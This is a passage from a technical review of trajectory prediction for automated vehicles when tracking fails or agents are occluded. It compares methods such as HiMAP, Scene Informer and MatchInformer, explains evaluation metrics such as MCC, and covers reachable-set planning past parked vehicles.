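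5. A decoder uses the recovered path, the final query, the current state and the map to predict six future paths.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same kind of update:

$$E^{t}_{occ}=E_L+g^t\odot\Phi(E^t_A\rightarrow E_L) \qquad\qquad Q^{t-1}=Q^t+\hat{g}^t\odot\Phi(E^t_{occ}\rightarrow Q^t)$$

Here $E_L$ contains the features of the lane segments, $E^t_A$ those of the detections at step $t$, and $E^t_{occ}$ those of the occupancy map. $Q^t$ is the query. $\Phi$ is attention that passes information in the direction of the arrow and accounts for relative positions. The gates $g^t$ and $\hat{g}^t$ control how much of this information the network adds, much like the gate in PRF.

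Tracing a car's past positions backwards in small steps helps to avoid confusing it with another car. Suppose the target is driving at 6 m/s, 9 m behind another car moving at the same speed. One and a half seconds ago, the other car was where the target is now, so a search of that frame for the detection nearest to the target's present position would find the wrong car. Between successive frames, however, the target moves only 0.6 m, so its own previous position is much closer than the other car's.

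The training data include each agent's true past, so training can penalise errors in the recovered path as well as in the forecast. On Argoverse 2, the recovered positions are off by 0.12 m on average.

### What HiMAP's test shows

The table compares HiMAP with QCNet on the Argoverse 2 benchmark:

| Predictor | Identities | minFDE₁ | minFDE₆ | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | Yes | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
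| QCNet | No | 11.59 m | 3.23 m | 52% |
| QCNet, fine-tuned | No | 5.16 m | 1.49 m | 21% |
| HiMAP | No | 4.61 m | 1.33 m | 17% |

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned QCNet by continuing to train its decoder with randomly masked histories. This removed 1.74 m of the 1.94 m increase in minFDE₆, or 90%. As with short tracks, most of the added error came from inputs unlike those the network was trained on. HiMAP removed another 0.16 m and reduced the miss rate by four percentage points. This advantage may come partly from training, since all of HiMAP was trained to work without identities, but only the decoder of QCNet was.

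With six paths, HiMAP is almost as accurate as QCNet with perfect tracking. With one path, HiMAP's final error is 0.31 m higher, which matters more to a planner that considers only the most likely path. Recovering the history helps more on Argoverse 1, where the minFDE₆ is 0.86 m for QCNet with identities, 1.24 m for the fine-tuned version without them and 0.94 m for HiMAP.

Using occupancy maps instead of past detections improves accuracy only slightly. On Argoverse 2's validation data, a version without any recovered history has a minFDE₆ of 1.46 m. Letting the query search directly through past detections reduces this to 1.40 m, and replacing those detections with occupancy maps reduces it to 1.38 m. Adding the better starting query and the summary of all the maps reduces it to 1.33 m. The maps also require much less computation in busy scenes than comparing the target with every past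 detection.

Xu and colleagues also found that QCNet needs 1.3 seconds of restored tracking to overtake HiMAP on average error, and 1.4 seconds on final error. Vehicles travel 10.7 m on average in that time, and fast ones can travel more than 30 m. Better training should shorten the delay, since the QCNet that Zhou and colleagues trained on one-second histories already has a slightly lower final error than HiMAP.

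The test is harsher than ordinary occlusion because it removes the identities of all agents at once, whereas a passing bus usually breaks only one or two tracks. The increase from 1.29 m to 3.23 m is therefore closer to the effect of restarting the whole tracker than to that of a typical tracking error.

In another respect the test is too easy, since it removes the identities but keeps the dataset's positions and velocities. A single camera image or lidar scan doesn't measure velocity, and many systems get it from the tracker. If the tracker fails, the velocity in HiMAP's query may be wrong or missing. A system that uses HiMAP as a fallback therefore needs another source of velocity, such as radar or a detector that combines several scans.

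Each recovered step of history also increases the average running time by 1.6%, so the 30 steps that gave the best accuracy would increase it by roughly half. On a slower computer, recovering only ten steps is a reasonable compromise, as it raises minFDE₆ from 1.33 m to 1.37 m.

### Keeping uncertain matches open

A tracker often produces useful information about agents' identities even when it can't determine them with certainty. Suppose a cyclist in the previous frame has an affinity (a score for how well two detections match) of 0.55 with one detection in the new frame and 0.45 with another. A normal tracker chooses the first and discards the scores, so the predictor can't distinguish this uncertain match from a certain one.

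In *Whose Track Is It Anyway?*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022) give the predictor the detections and the full tables of affinities between frames instead of finished tracks. Compared with standard predictors that use tracks, this reduced prediction errors by up to 57.9%, and by up to 88.6% in scenes with tracking errors.

*Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) trains the affinities and the forecast together. Adding longer-term motion to the short-term information used to calculate the affinities reduced the final error by about 2%.

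Affinities are more informative than HiMAP's occupancy maps while the matching stage works, because they include evidence about which agent is which. HiMAP needs no scores from the tracker, so it can keep predicting even when matching fails completely. The two methods were tested differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues keep the tracks but tell the predictor how uncertain each position is. Their program turns the matching costs $c_k$ of the candidate detections into weights $w_k$ with a softmax, so that a lower cost gives a higher weight. It then combines the candidates' positions $\mu_k$ into an average $\mu$ and calculates the uncertainty

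$$\Sigma=\sum_k w_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^T$$

where $\Sigma_k$ is the position uncertainty of candidate $k$. The first sum reflects imprecise detections, and the second reflects doubt about which detection is the right one. If two candidates 2 m apart have equal weights, the average lies midway between them and the second sum adds a standard deviation of 1 m along the line joining them. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it adds 0.6 m.

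In tests with a real tracker on street-camera recordings from Oxford, the method reduced the minADE₂₀ of the pedestrian predictor MART from 0.81 m to 0.51 m. All the versions in this comparison received the uncertainty as input, so the improvement came from training. Training on simulated tracking errors reduced the prediction error to 0.58 m, and distillation from a teacher with clean tracks reduced it further. Another predictor, VISTA, had a prediction error of 0.64 m when the simulated tracking errors persisted from one frame to the next, as real ones do, and 0.92 m when they were independent between frames.

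A separate comparison found that the uncertainty input also helped all three predictors tested, but it doesn't distinguish doubt about identity from imprecise detection. The method doesn't need access to the tracker's internal costs. Costs based on the overlap between boxes gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than the tracker's own costs.

### Forecasts that continue while an agent is hidden

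HiMAP starts from a current detection, so it can't forecast a hidden agent. *Streaming Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Pang, Ramanan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case with a benchmark built from Argoverse tracking data. The benchmark requires a forecast for every vehicle in every frame, whether or not the vehicle is visible.

The Predictive Streamer method can be added to an existing predictor. When a vehicle disappears, the program moves it one step along the most probable path from the previous forecast. It treats the result as the vehicle's current position, makes a new forecast and repeats this until the vehicle returns. A learned version of the Kalman filter then combines each new forecast with the previous one, so the predicted paths change less abruptly.

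The baseline uses an ordinary Kalman filter to estimate hidden positions. These are the results for moving vehicles, using the predictor VectorNet:

| Method | Hidden, minFDE₆ | Hidden, minFDE₁ | Visible, minFDE₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter for hidden positions | 4.05 m | 9.39 m | 1.70 m |
| Predicted path for hidden positions | 3.22 m | 7.84 m | 1.70 m |
| With the learned filter added | 3.03 m | 7.42 m | 1.67 m |

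The complete method reduces the final error for hidden vehicles by 25%, mostly by following the predicted path. With another predictor, mmTransformer, the reduction is 16%. Féry found that constant-velocity filling gave a lower final error for hidden people, but the two findings may not conflict. Pang and colleagues tested only vehicles, whose paths depend heavily on the lanes, and their predictor has a map of the lanes while a Kalman filter does not.

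Forecasts for hidden vehicles remain poor. With one predicted path, the final error is still 7.42 m, and the miss rate doesn't improve. A planner should therefore use several predicted paths for a hidden vehicle.

The benchmark also assumes a perfect tracker. It supplies the true positions of visible vehicles and removes a vehicle only if it never reappears, which a real tracker has no way to determine in advance. The results therefore include no ghosts that stay in the scene indefinitely, no broken identities and no wrong matches. The 25% reduction reflects better estimates of hidden positions, and a real tracker could lose some of it by confusing agents when they return.

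Later streaming predictors have focused on making successive forecasts more accurate and consistent. RealMotion, from *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024), carries forward both the scene context and its earlier forecasts, as SHARP does. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reviews streaming methods and mentions an occlusion module only in Pang and colleagues' work. SHARP's main results are for Argoverse 2, whose scored agents have no missing steps, so they don't show whether SHARP would do better for a hidden vehicle.

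### When to switch to a fallback

The right response depends on what has failed, so the system should choose one for each agent:

| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Long and consistent track | Normal predictor |
| Visible agent with a new identity, but earlier detections that could belong to it | HiMAP until the new track is long enough |
| Two detections that fit one track almost equally well | Predictor that accepts affinities or position uncertainty, or HiMAP if there is none |
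| Agent that has only just arrived | Predictor trained on short histories |
| Agent hidden at the moment | State carried forward, with several possible paths |
| Tracker restarted or not working | HiMAP for every visible agent |

HiMAP's results suggest switching even when a tracking failure is fairly unlikely. If the track is sound, using HiMAP instead of QCNet raises minFDE₆ by 0.04 m. If the identities are lost, it avoids an increase of 1.90 m. Let $p$ be the probability that the track is wrong. Switching then reduces the expected error if

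$$1.90\,p>0.04\,(1-p)$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 2%. The threshold is higher if one broken track does less harm than the loss of all identities, as seems likely. If switching avoids an error of only 0.5 m, the threshold is about 7%. It is also higher for a system whose normal predictor is better than QCNet. DeMo has a minFDE₆ of 1.17 m with tracking and 3.16 m without, which gives a threshold of 8%.

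To estimate this probability, the system can look for new identities in places where no agent could have arrived unseen, matches where a second candidate fit almost as well, and sudden changes in the forecast. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (Yu and Zhou, 2021) uses this kind of forecast inconsistency to correct the tracks. The limit on forecast changes shouldn't be too strict, because in Pang and colleagues' test, successive forecasts for visible moving vehicles differed by about half a metre on average even with perfect tracking.

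The system can return to a standard QCNet after about 1.4 seconds of reliable tracking, or probably within a second if the predictor was trained on short histories. It should blend the two forecasts during the change, since an abrupt switch could make the planner brake unnecessarily.

Xu and colleagues tested HiMAP and QCNet separately but did not test a system that switches between them. A test of such a system should break the identities of a few agents at a time, at the moments when a real tracker loses them, and count both the unnecessary switches and the errors avoided.

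## Inferring agents that have not been seen

A tracker can follow a hidden cyclist only if a sensor detected her before she was hidden, so it will miss a cyclist who was already behind a van when the automated car arrived. The best evidence that she is there is often the behaviour of drivers who can see her. Occlusion inference uses such behaviour to estimate whether an unseen area contains an agent and how that agent may move.

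### Braking as evidence

Suppose a taxi in the next lane brakes as it nears a crossing, and blocks the automated car's view of the far side. A pedestrian may have stepped out in front of the taxi, but the driver may also be stopping for a passenger. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each explanation before the braking by the probability that it would cause the braking. The numbers in this example are invented:

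| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of braking | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | 5% | 90% | 0.045 | 32% |
| Passenger at the kerb | 10% | 80% | 0.080 | 56% |
| Neither | 85% | 2% | 0.017 | 12% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.142. Braking raises the probability of a pedestrian from 5% to 32%, but a passenger is still the more likely explanation. A program that left out the passenger would compare 0.045 with 0.019 (95% × 2%) and calculate a 70% probability of a pedestrian.

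Further evidence can distinguish the two explanations. If four out of five taxis signal before stopping for a passenger and this one doesn't, the product for the passenger explanation falls to 0.016 and the probability of a pedestrian rises to 58%.

If the taxi keeps its speed instead, the probability of a pedestrian falls to 0.6%. This figure depends on the assumption that the driver would notice a pedestrian and brake nine times out of ten. It would be far too low if the driver was looking at a phone, or if a parked van hid the pedestrian from the taxi as well.

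### From driver behaviour to maps of hidden areas

Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, turned this reasoning into a mapping method. They use an occupancy grid, which divides the road into cells and gives the probability that each one contains something. For cell $i$ the program calculates

$$p(m_i\mid z,a)=\frac{p(a\mid m_i)\,p(m_i\mid z)}{p(a)}$$

where $m_i$ is the state of the cell (occupied or free), $z$ is the sensor data and $a$ is the action of a visible driver. The action enters the formula in the same way as a lidar reading would.

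To learn how drivers react, the researchers had five people drive towards a crossing in a simulator. In half of the 1,440 runs, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The program sorted the drivers' behaviour into ten typical actions, based on their distance to the crossing and their speed and acceleration over the last half second. The map's error was 0.169 when the program used the driver's action and 1.085 when it didn't, where zero is a perfect map. But all the data came from the same five drivers and one type of scene, so this is close to the best result to be expected.

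The method did less well on JAAD, a set of real recordings from cars approaching pedestrians. The table gives the probability that it assigned to the pedestrian's true position. Without the driver's action, this would be 0.064 every time:

| Driver's action | Probability at the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
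| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car is strong evidence of a hidden pedestrian, while a slowing car adds only a quarter to the original probability. When the car was moving fast, the method almost ruled out the place where the pedestrian was. Afolabi and colleagues explain that a constant speed gives little information about hidden obstacles, and that such cases were rare in their data. These cases are also the most dangerous, because a driver who hasn't noticed a pedestrian doesn't slow down. A cautious system should therefore let braking raise the probability of a hidden pedestrian, but limit how far steady driving can lower it.

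*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to several drivers and allows for more than one explanation of a driver's behaviour. Its network takes one second of a driver's track and assigns a probability to each of 100 learned maps of the area ahead. For one driver moving at constant speed, the two most likely maps, an open lane and a lane full of traffic, had almost equal probabilities.

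The program then combines the maps from all visible drivers with the Dempster–Shafer rule, which can reserve part of the belief for "unknown" (Itkina and colleagues reserve 5%). If two drivers' maps each give a cell a 70% chance of being occupied, the combined figure is 82%. This treats each driver's behaviour as independent evidence, so if both had stopped for the same red light, the program would count one cause twice. The researchers tested the program at a junction without traffic lights, and they suggest adding the state of traffic lights in future work.

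At this junction, the method correctly classified 66% of the occupied hidden cells and 72% of the free ones. Afolabi and colleagues' driver model, with the same rule for combining drivers, correctly classified 83% of the occupied cells and 68% of the free ones. The older model found more of the hidden traffic partly because it was more likely to classify cells as occupied, so the choice between them depends on how serious a false alarm would be.

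An occupancy map doesn't show where a hidden agent is going. *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (Christianos, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second network, which uses the inferred map and the road layout to generate possible paths out of the hidden area.

### Scene Informer's anchor points

Scene Informer, whose results for visible agents appear above, estimates occupancy and paths in a single network. It works as follows:

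1. The program places anchor points in a hidden area. It can choose only the areas that matter, such as the part of a side street that the ego vehicle's path will cross. Each visible agent also gets an anchor at its latest position.
2. Small networks encode the visible agents' tracks and the lines of the road map, and a transformer encoder relates them to each other.
3. A transformer decoder lets each anchor attend to the encoded scene and to the other anchors.
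4. For each anchor, the network outputs the probability that an agent is there and seven possible paths with their own probabilities.

During training, the loss checks the occupancy estimate at every anchor, but checks the paths only where there is an agent.

Lange and colleagues give an example of how the behaviour of visible vehicles changes the network's predictions. In the original scene, one vehicle is stationary, another is moving forward, and the network gives an anchor in the middle of the junction a low probability of being occupied. When they edit the tracks so that the first vehicle approaches quickly and the second stands still, the network gives the anchor a very high probability of being occupied, and most of its predicted paths cross the junction from left to right instead of from top to bottom.

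The table compares the methods on Waymo data when every nearby agent blocks the view:

| Method | Occupied anchors classified correctly | Free anchors classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues' method | 66.5% | 40.7% |
| Itkina and colleagues' method | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Scene Informer | 80.5% | 72.8% |

At the lowest occlusion level, Scene Informer's figures are 78.4% and 75.6%. Scene Informer also receives the road map, which the older methods lack, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the transformer.

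Its paths for hidden agents have a minFDE of 1.63 m over four seconds at full occlusion, compared with 4.00 m for the standard predictor. A version trained only on hidden agents has a minFDE of 2.19 m, so learning to predict visible agents helps with hidden ones. These errors are calculated only where there really was an agent, so they exclude paths predicted for agents that don't exist. *Don't double it* reports a lower error of 1.31 m for its own model, MatchInformer. Without the separate estimate of heading, the error rises to 1.51 m, so the heading accounts for most of the improvement. The estimated heading can still be badly wrong. In one example, MatchInformer gives possible cars in the oncoming lane the same heading as cars on the near side of the road.

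*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) reports that precise prediction of hidden agents' paths is still difficult because blind zones are so uncertain.

### Why one hidden car sets off many alarms

Because almost all anchors are free, an accuracy of 73% on free anchors still produces many false alarms. If 6 of 1,000 anchors were occupied, Scene Informer, with its accuracy at full occlusion, would correctly mark about 5 of them and wrongly mark about 270 free ones as occupied. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be just under 2%.

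*Don't double it* measured Scene Informer's average precision at 0.0184, which means about one in 54 of the hidden agents it inferred was correct. Many of the other 53 cluster around a real car, so they aren't necessarily 53 cars that don't exist. But a planner has to check several possible paths for each one.

The training loss encourages these clusters. Empty anchors vastly outnumber occupied ones, so Scene Informer's loss gives an occupied anchor 50 times the weight of an empty one. Otherwise the network could do well by calling everything empty. If an anchor has a true probability $q$ of being occupied, the output that minimises the expected loss is

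$$p^*=\frac{50q}{50q+(1-q)}$$

Suppose the network infers that one car is hidden at one of nine equally likely anchors. The true probability at each anchor is 11%, but the output that minimises this loss is 86%, so the network reports nine probable cars. The loss favours an output above 50% for any anchor with a true probability above about 2%.

The loss also penalises near misses too heavily. If the network marks the anchor next to the correct one, the loss counts both a missed car and a false alarm, even though the estimate is only 1.5 m off, so marking all the nearby anchors is safer.

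MatchInformer changes which anchor the loss treats as correct. Before calculating the loss, its training program pairs each real agent with exactly one anchor. The cost of pairing anchor $n$ with agent $g$ is

$$C_{g,n}=\lambda_{pos}\,d_{g,n}-\lambda_{class}\,P_n(\text{class of }g)$$

where $d_{g,n}$ is the distance between the predicted and true positions, $P_n$ is the probability that the network gives to the agent's class (car, pedestrian or bicycle), and the two $\lambda$ are fixed weights.

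Suppose that anchor A is exactly on a hidden car but has a car probability of only 0.2, while anchor B is 1.5 m away with a probability of 0.8. If both weights are 1, A scores −0.2 and B scores 0.7, so the program pairs the car with A, which has the lower score. If the class weight is 3, A scores −0.6 and B scores −0.9, so it chooses B. The loss then favours the confident estimate at B, with a small penalty for the distance. It trains every other anchor, including A, to output "no agent", so a second prediction of the same car counts as an error.

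When several agents are hidden, the program pairs them with anchors using Hungarian matching, a standard algorithm that finds the set of pairs with the lowest total score. Choosing the lowest-scoring pair first can miss that set. For example, car 1 might score −0.9 with anchor P and −0.7 with Q, while car 2 scores −0.8 with P and 0.5 with Q. Pairing car 1 with P first leaves car 2 with Q, for a total of −0.4. Hungarian matching pairs car 1 with Q and car 2 with P, for a total of −1.5. The program does this matching only in training, when the true positions are known, so it doesn't slow down the forecasts.

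### Measuring success when most places are empty

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) scores a yes-or-no classification with a single number:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TN\cdot TP-FN\cdot FP}{\sqrt{(TN+FN)(TN+FP)(TP+FN)(TP+FP)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of occupied places marked as occupied, $FP$ the number of free places marked as occupied, $TN$ the number of free places marked as free, and $FN$ the number of occupied places marked as free. A score of +1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong.

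*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) recommends the MCC because it is high only when four rates are all high. These are sensitivity, the share of occupied places that the model finds; specificity, the share of free places that it marks as free; precision, the share of places marked as occupied that really are occupied; and negative predictive value, the share of places marked as free that really are free.

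Consider two invented models and 1,000 places, 10 of them occupied:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied, marked as occupied (TP) | 8 | 6 |
| Free, marked as occupied (FP) | 92 | 6 |
| Occupied, marked as free (FN) | 2 | 4 |
| Free, marked as free (TN) | 898 | 984 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 91% | 99% |
| Precision | 8% | 50% |
| MCC | 0.23 | 0.54 |

For model X, the calculation is

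$$\frac{898\cdot 8-2\cdot 92}{\sqrt{900\cdot 990\cdot 10\cdot 100}}=\frac{7000}{29850}=0.23$$

Model X looks good on sensitivity and specificity, but 92 of its 100 alarms are false. Accuracy is no better a guide, because a model that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of places correctly, as model Y does.

Model Y has the higher coefficient even though it misses twice as many agents. Swapping $FP$ and $FN$ in the formula leaves the result unchanged, so a missed pedestrian counts no more than a false alarm. Sensitivity therefore also matters when choosing a model for a vehicle.

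*Don't double it* retrained Scene Informer and compared it with MatchInformer. A tolerance of 2 m means that an alarm within 2 m of a real agent counts as correct:

| Model | Little occlusion, 2 m | Full occlusion, exact | Full occlusion, 2 m | Full occlusion, 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Informer | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| MatchInformer, with paths | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MatchInformer, occupancy only | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

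At full occlusion and 2 m, the coefficient rises from 0.18 to 0.31, or to 0.28 if the model also predicts paths. The relative improvement is large, but 0.31 is still closer to chance than to a perfect score.

*Don't double it* attributes the improvement to Hungarian matching, which is plausible because the matching directly penalises duplicates. But MatchInformer also distinguishes types of agent, can shift its anchors and has less than a quarter as many parameters, and the comparison includes no version that differs only in the matching. The comparison also omits MatchInformer's sensitivity, so some of the gain could come from raising fewer alarms while missing more agents.

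### Agents seen earlier and agents never seen

All these scores combine two tasks. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (Mun, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) calls an occlusion short-term if the hidden agent was visible at some point in the observation window, and long-term if it wasn't. A network can extrapolate from the agent's own movement when the occlusion is short-term, but otherwise it can use only the behaviour of other agents and the layout of the scene.

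Whether a case is short-term or long-term depends on how much history the model uses. A motorcycle that has been behind a van for 1.5 seconds is a long-term case for a model with one second of history, although the observing vehicle's tracker may still have the motorcycle's earlier positions. A system can turn some long-term cases into short-term ones by keeping a longer history.

*Don't double it* illustrates the difference with two scenes, each with one hidden car that was seen earlier and one that was never seen. Both models found the car seen earlier in both scenes, though Scene Informer marked a large area around it and MatchInformer marked only two or three points. Both missed the never-seen car in the first scene. In the second, both gave some probability to the area where it was. Scene Informer marked a wide area, while MatchInformer marked a few points, some slightly out of place.

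Past views can also show that an area is empty. In some scenes, one side of the hidden area had been visible shortly before. MatchInformer correctly gave that side a low probability of being occupied, while Scene Informer often marked it as occupied.

Neither paper reports accuracy separately for agents that were never seen. An MCC of 0.31 could therefore come mostly from extrapolating known tracks, with little success at finding unseen agents. A tester could separate the two groups using the existing labels, by running the same ray casting and sorting hidden agents by whether they are visible at any step of the window, and then report the sensitivity for each group.

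Mun and colleagues tested the value of inference for a robot crossing a simulated crowd of six people, with a view of only 3 m. Their robot learns to turn its partial view into the same internal description that a second network derives from the complete scene. In one example, a person's sudden turn leads it to infer someone hidden on that person's other side. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision:

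| Training | Partial view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Without the inference components | 82% | 87% |
| With the inference components | 91% | 97% |

The components raise the success rate by nine percentage points when the robot has a partial view, and by ten when it can see everyone and has nobody to infer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better training in general. The robot's estimated maps also matched the occupied cells less well than its raw observations did, though the researchers point out that the maps emphasise people who could get in the robot's way over an exact reconstruction of the scene.

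### Giving each possible pedestrian an existence variable

Scene Informer gives a separate probability for each point, so nine neighbouring points at 86% could mean one car or nine. It also makes each prediction from only one second of history, without using its earlier predictions. *Navigation under uncertainty* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each possible pedestrian as an object that may or may not exist.

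The idea comes from Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, who modelled how a human driver passes an object that could hide a pedestrian. A variable $I$ is one if the pedestrian exists and zero if not. A second variable $v$ is one if the line of sight to the pedestrian's position is clear. The driver observes the pedestrian only if both are one:

$$o=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } I=1 \text{ and } v=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

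Seeing nobody is therefore also evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian exists, and $h$ the share of the pedestrian's possible positions that are still hidden. If the visible part is empty, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(I=1\mid \text{nobody seen})=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)}$$

Given the braking taxi, the probability of a hidden agent starts at 32%. Once the automated car has moved far enough to see that half of the hidden area is empty, the probability falls to 19%. It falls to 4.5% when the car can see that 90% of the area is empty, and to zero when it can see that all of it is.

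Wei and colleagues extend this to whole scenes by allowing for up to two pedestrians behind each vehicle that blocks the view. For each possible pedestrian, the program stores a probability of existence and a bell-shaped distribution over positions. When a pedestrian comes into view, several of these possible pedestrians may match equally well, so the program weighs the alternatives instead of choosing one immediately.

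In an example from the Waymo data, the ego vehicle drives past a row of parked cars. The distributions behind these cars shrink as more of the area comes into view, and most disappear. One of two pedestrians hidden at the start becomes visible, and a distribution narrows to the correct position.

The examples are the only results for hidden pedestrians, so there is no error rate to compare with MatchInformer's. The model assumes that hidden pedestrians stand still. A real pedestrian could walk from the part about to come into view to the part that is still hidden, so the probability should fall more slowly than in the calculation above. The model also assumes that no pedestrian appears or disappears during an episode, so it can't represent a person who comes out of a shop behind the parked cars a moment later.

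The model's largest limitation is that it doesn't use other drivers' behaviour to infer hidden agents. It treats every agent's motion as independent, so a taxi's braking doesn't change the estimated probability that a pedestrian is in front of it. A learned network could estimate the initial probability from such behaviour, and the model could then use its existence variable to update that probability as the view changes. None of these papers tests that combination.

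### Which hidden agents matter

Most hidden agents have no effect on what the ego vehicle should do. Christianos and colleagues used nuScenes to compare a planner given full information about the hidden agents in the data with one that ignored them. The two planners produced identical paths in 98% of the test scenes.

The researchers then scored each planned path by its cost in hindsight, including the risk of collision with the hidden agents. The table shows how far the cost exceeded that of the planner with full knowledge:

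| Planner | All scenes | Scenes where hidden agents mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden agents | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Uses inferred paths | 8.9% | 6.0% |

Inference helped in the few scenes where it was needed, but it made the plans worse on average because the planner kept avoiding agents that weren't there. Whether inference is worth using depends on how heavily collisions are penalised. Fewer false alarms would improve the plans either way.

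In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) train vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in text, to identify hidden agents relevant to the ego vehicle's planning. They rank each agent by how much knowing about it would change the vehicle's planned path. GPT-5 was given the hidden agent's type and position and wrote labels for the 1,250 highest-ranking two-second clips from nuScenes. The best model answered 59% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on average. It named the right type of agent in 74% of cases, but chose the right direction from eight options in only 50%.

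These figures don't measure how well the models infer agents that nobody has seen. "Hidden" here includes agents that are up to 40% visible, so the images may show part of a car's roof or a pedestrian's legs. Chahe and colleagues also selected only clips that contain an important hidden agent, so the test can't measure how often a model would warn of one on an empty street.

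## Planning around areas that no sensor can see

Occlusion inference still raises too many false alarms, and misses too many hidden agents, for a planner to rely on it alone. But a planner can guide a car safely past a parked van without knowing whether a pedestrian is behind it, by calculating where a pedestrian could reach before the car has passed and choosing a speed that leaves room to stop.

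### A safe speed past a parked van

A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² needs 13.3 m to stop:

$$d_{stop}=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}=10\cdot 0.5+\frac{10^2}{2\cdot 6}=13.3\text{ m}$$

Suppose a pedestrian walks out at 2 m/s from behind the van, which is 1 m from the car's path. She reaches the path in 0.5 seconds, when the car has covered 5 m and is only starting to brake. If the car was less than 5 m away when she appeared, its front passes before she gets there. If it was more than 13.3 m away, it can stop. If it was between 5 m and 13.3 m away, it will hit her unless she leaves its path in time.

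This danger zone disappears if the car can always either pass first or stop. With $t_p$ for the time she needs to reach the path, that requires

$$v\le 2a\,(t_p-t_r)$$

| Distance from van to car's path | Time she needs | Danger zone at 10 m/s | Highest speed with no danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 s | 5–13.3 m away | None |
| 2 m | 1.0 s | 10–13.3 m away | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 3 m | 1.5 s | None | 12 m/s (43 km/h) |

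Moving 1 m further from parked vehicles therefore raises the safe speed by 6 m/s. A faster reaction also raises it. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car could pass at 3.6 m/s with only 1 m of space. The calculation ignores the car's length, so the pedestrian could still walk into its side.

### Reachable sets

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, extend this reasoning to whole traffic scenes. A reachable set contains every position, speed and heading that an agent could have at a given time without exceeding stated limits. Their method works as follows:

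1. The program takes the field of view, the area in which the sensors are certain to detect every road user.
2. Wherever the edge of this area crosses a lane, cycle path or pavement, it places a phantom, a hypothetical road user who may be about to come into view. The phantom has a range of speeds, from zero to the limit for its type, and a phantom pedestrian may be walking in any direction.
3. It discards phantoms that could not affect the car.
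4. It calculates the area that each detected road user and each phantom could occupy during each future time interval.
5. The planner accepts a path only if it avoids all these areas and, in most cases, ends with the car stationary. If no new path qualifies, the car continues on the last accepted one, which brings it to a stop.

In step 4, the program calculates several simple areas and keeps only the part they all share. One area comes from the limit on acceleration, another from the limit on speed, and others from the road layout and traffic rules. Each area contains every permitted movement, so the shared part does too. For example, if a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s can accelerate at 1 m/s², the area from the acceleration limit extends 4 m ahead of her after two seconds. If the speed limit for pedestrians is 2 m/s, she reaches it after one second and can cover only 3.5 m, which is within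 that area.

Koschi and Althoff's default limits are:

| Road user | Highest speed | Highest acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s² |
| Cyclist | 12 m/s | 3.5 m/s² |
| Motor vehicle | 20% above the legal limit | 8.0 m/s² |

By default, the program also assumes that vehicles don't reverse or use lanes meant for the opposite direction. If a detected road user breaks one of these rules, the program relaxes the rule for that road user. In four test drives near Munich, it raised the assumed speed limit for 5.8% of the 15,650 pedestrians it recorded, to 3.4 m/s on average. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors or an incomplete map, but some road users did break the rules.

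The program can't make this correction for someone it hasn't detected. A child who runs out at 3 m/s is faster than the default phantom pedestrian, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. A designer can raise the phantom pedestrian's maximum speed near schools, but the vehicle must then drive more slowly.

The tests also covered much less than the guarantee. Koschi and Althoff tested occlusion only at one simulated junction, where the program created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles. On public roads, they ran the prediction live in the test car but assumed a rectangular field of view without occlusions. They ran the planner afterwards on the recorded data because the authorities had not yet approved it for road use. The planner found a safe path in all but a few situations, and prediction took about 10 milliseconds on average.

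### The cost of assuming the worst

The usual objection to reachable sets is that they make a car too cautious. When parked cars are 1 m from the car's path, the rule in the first row of the table above allows no speed at all. A planner that applied it strictly would never enter such a street, although people drive down streets like this every day. Koschi and Althoff reply that they found no excessive caution in earlier work, and that their planner coped with crowded roads. But the test drives left out occlusions, so they don't show whether the planner would be too cautious on a street full of parked cars.

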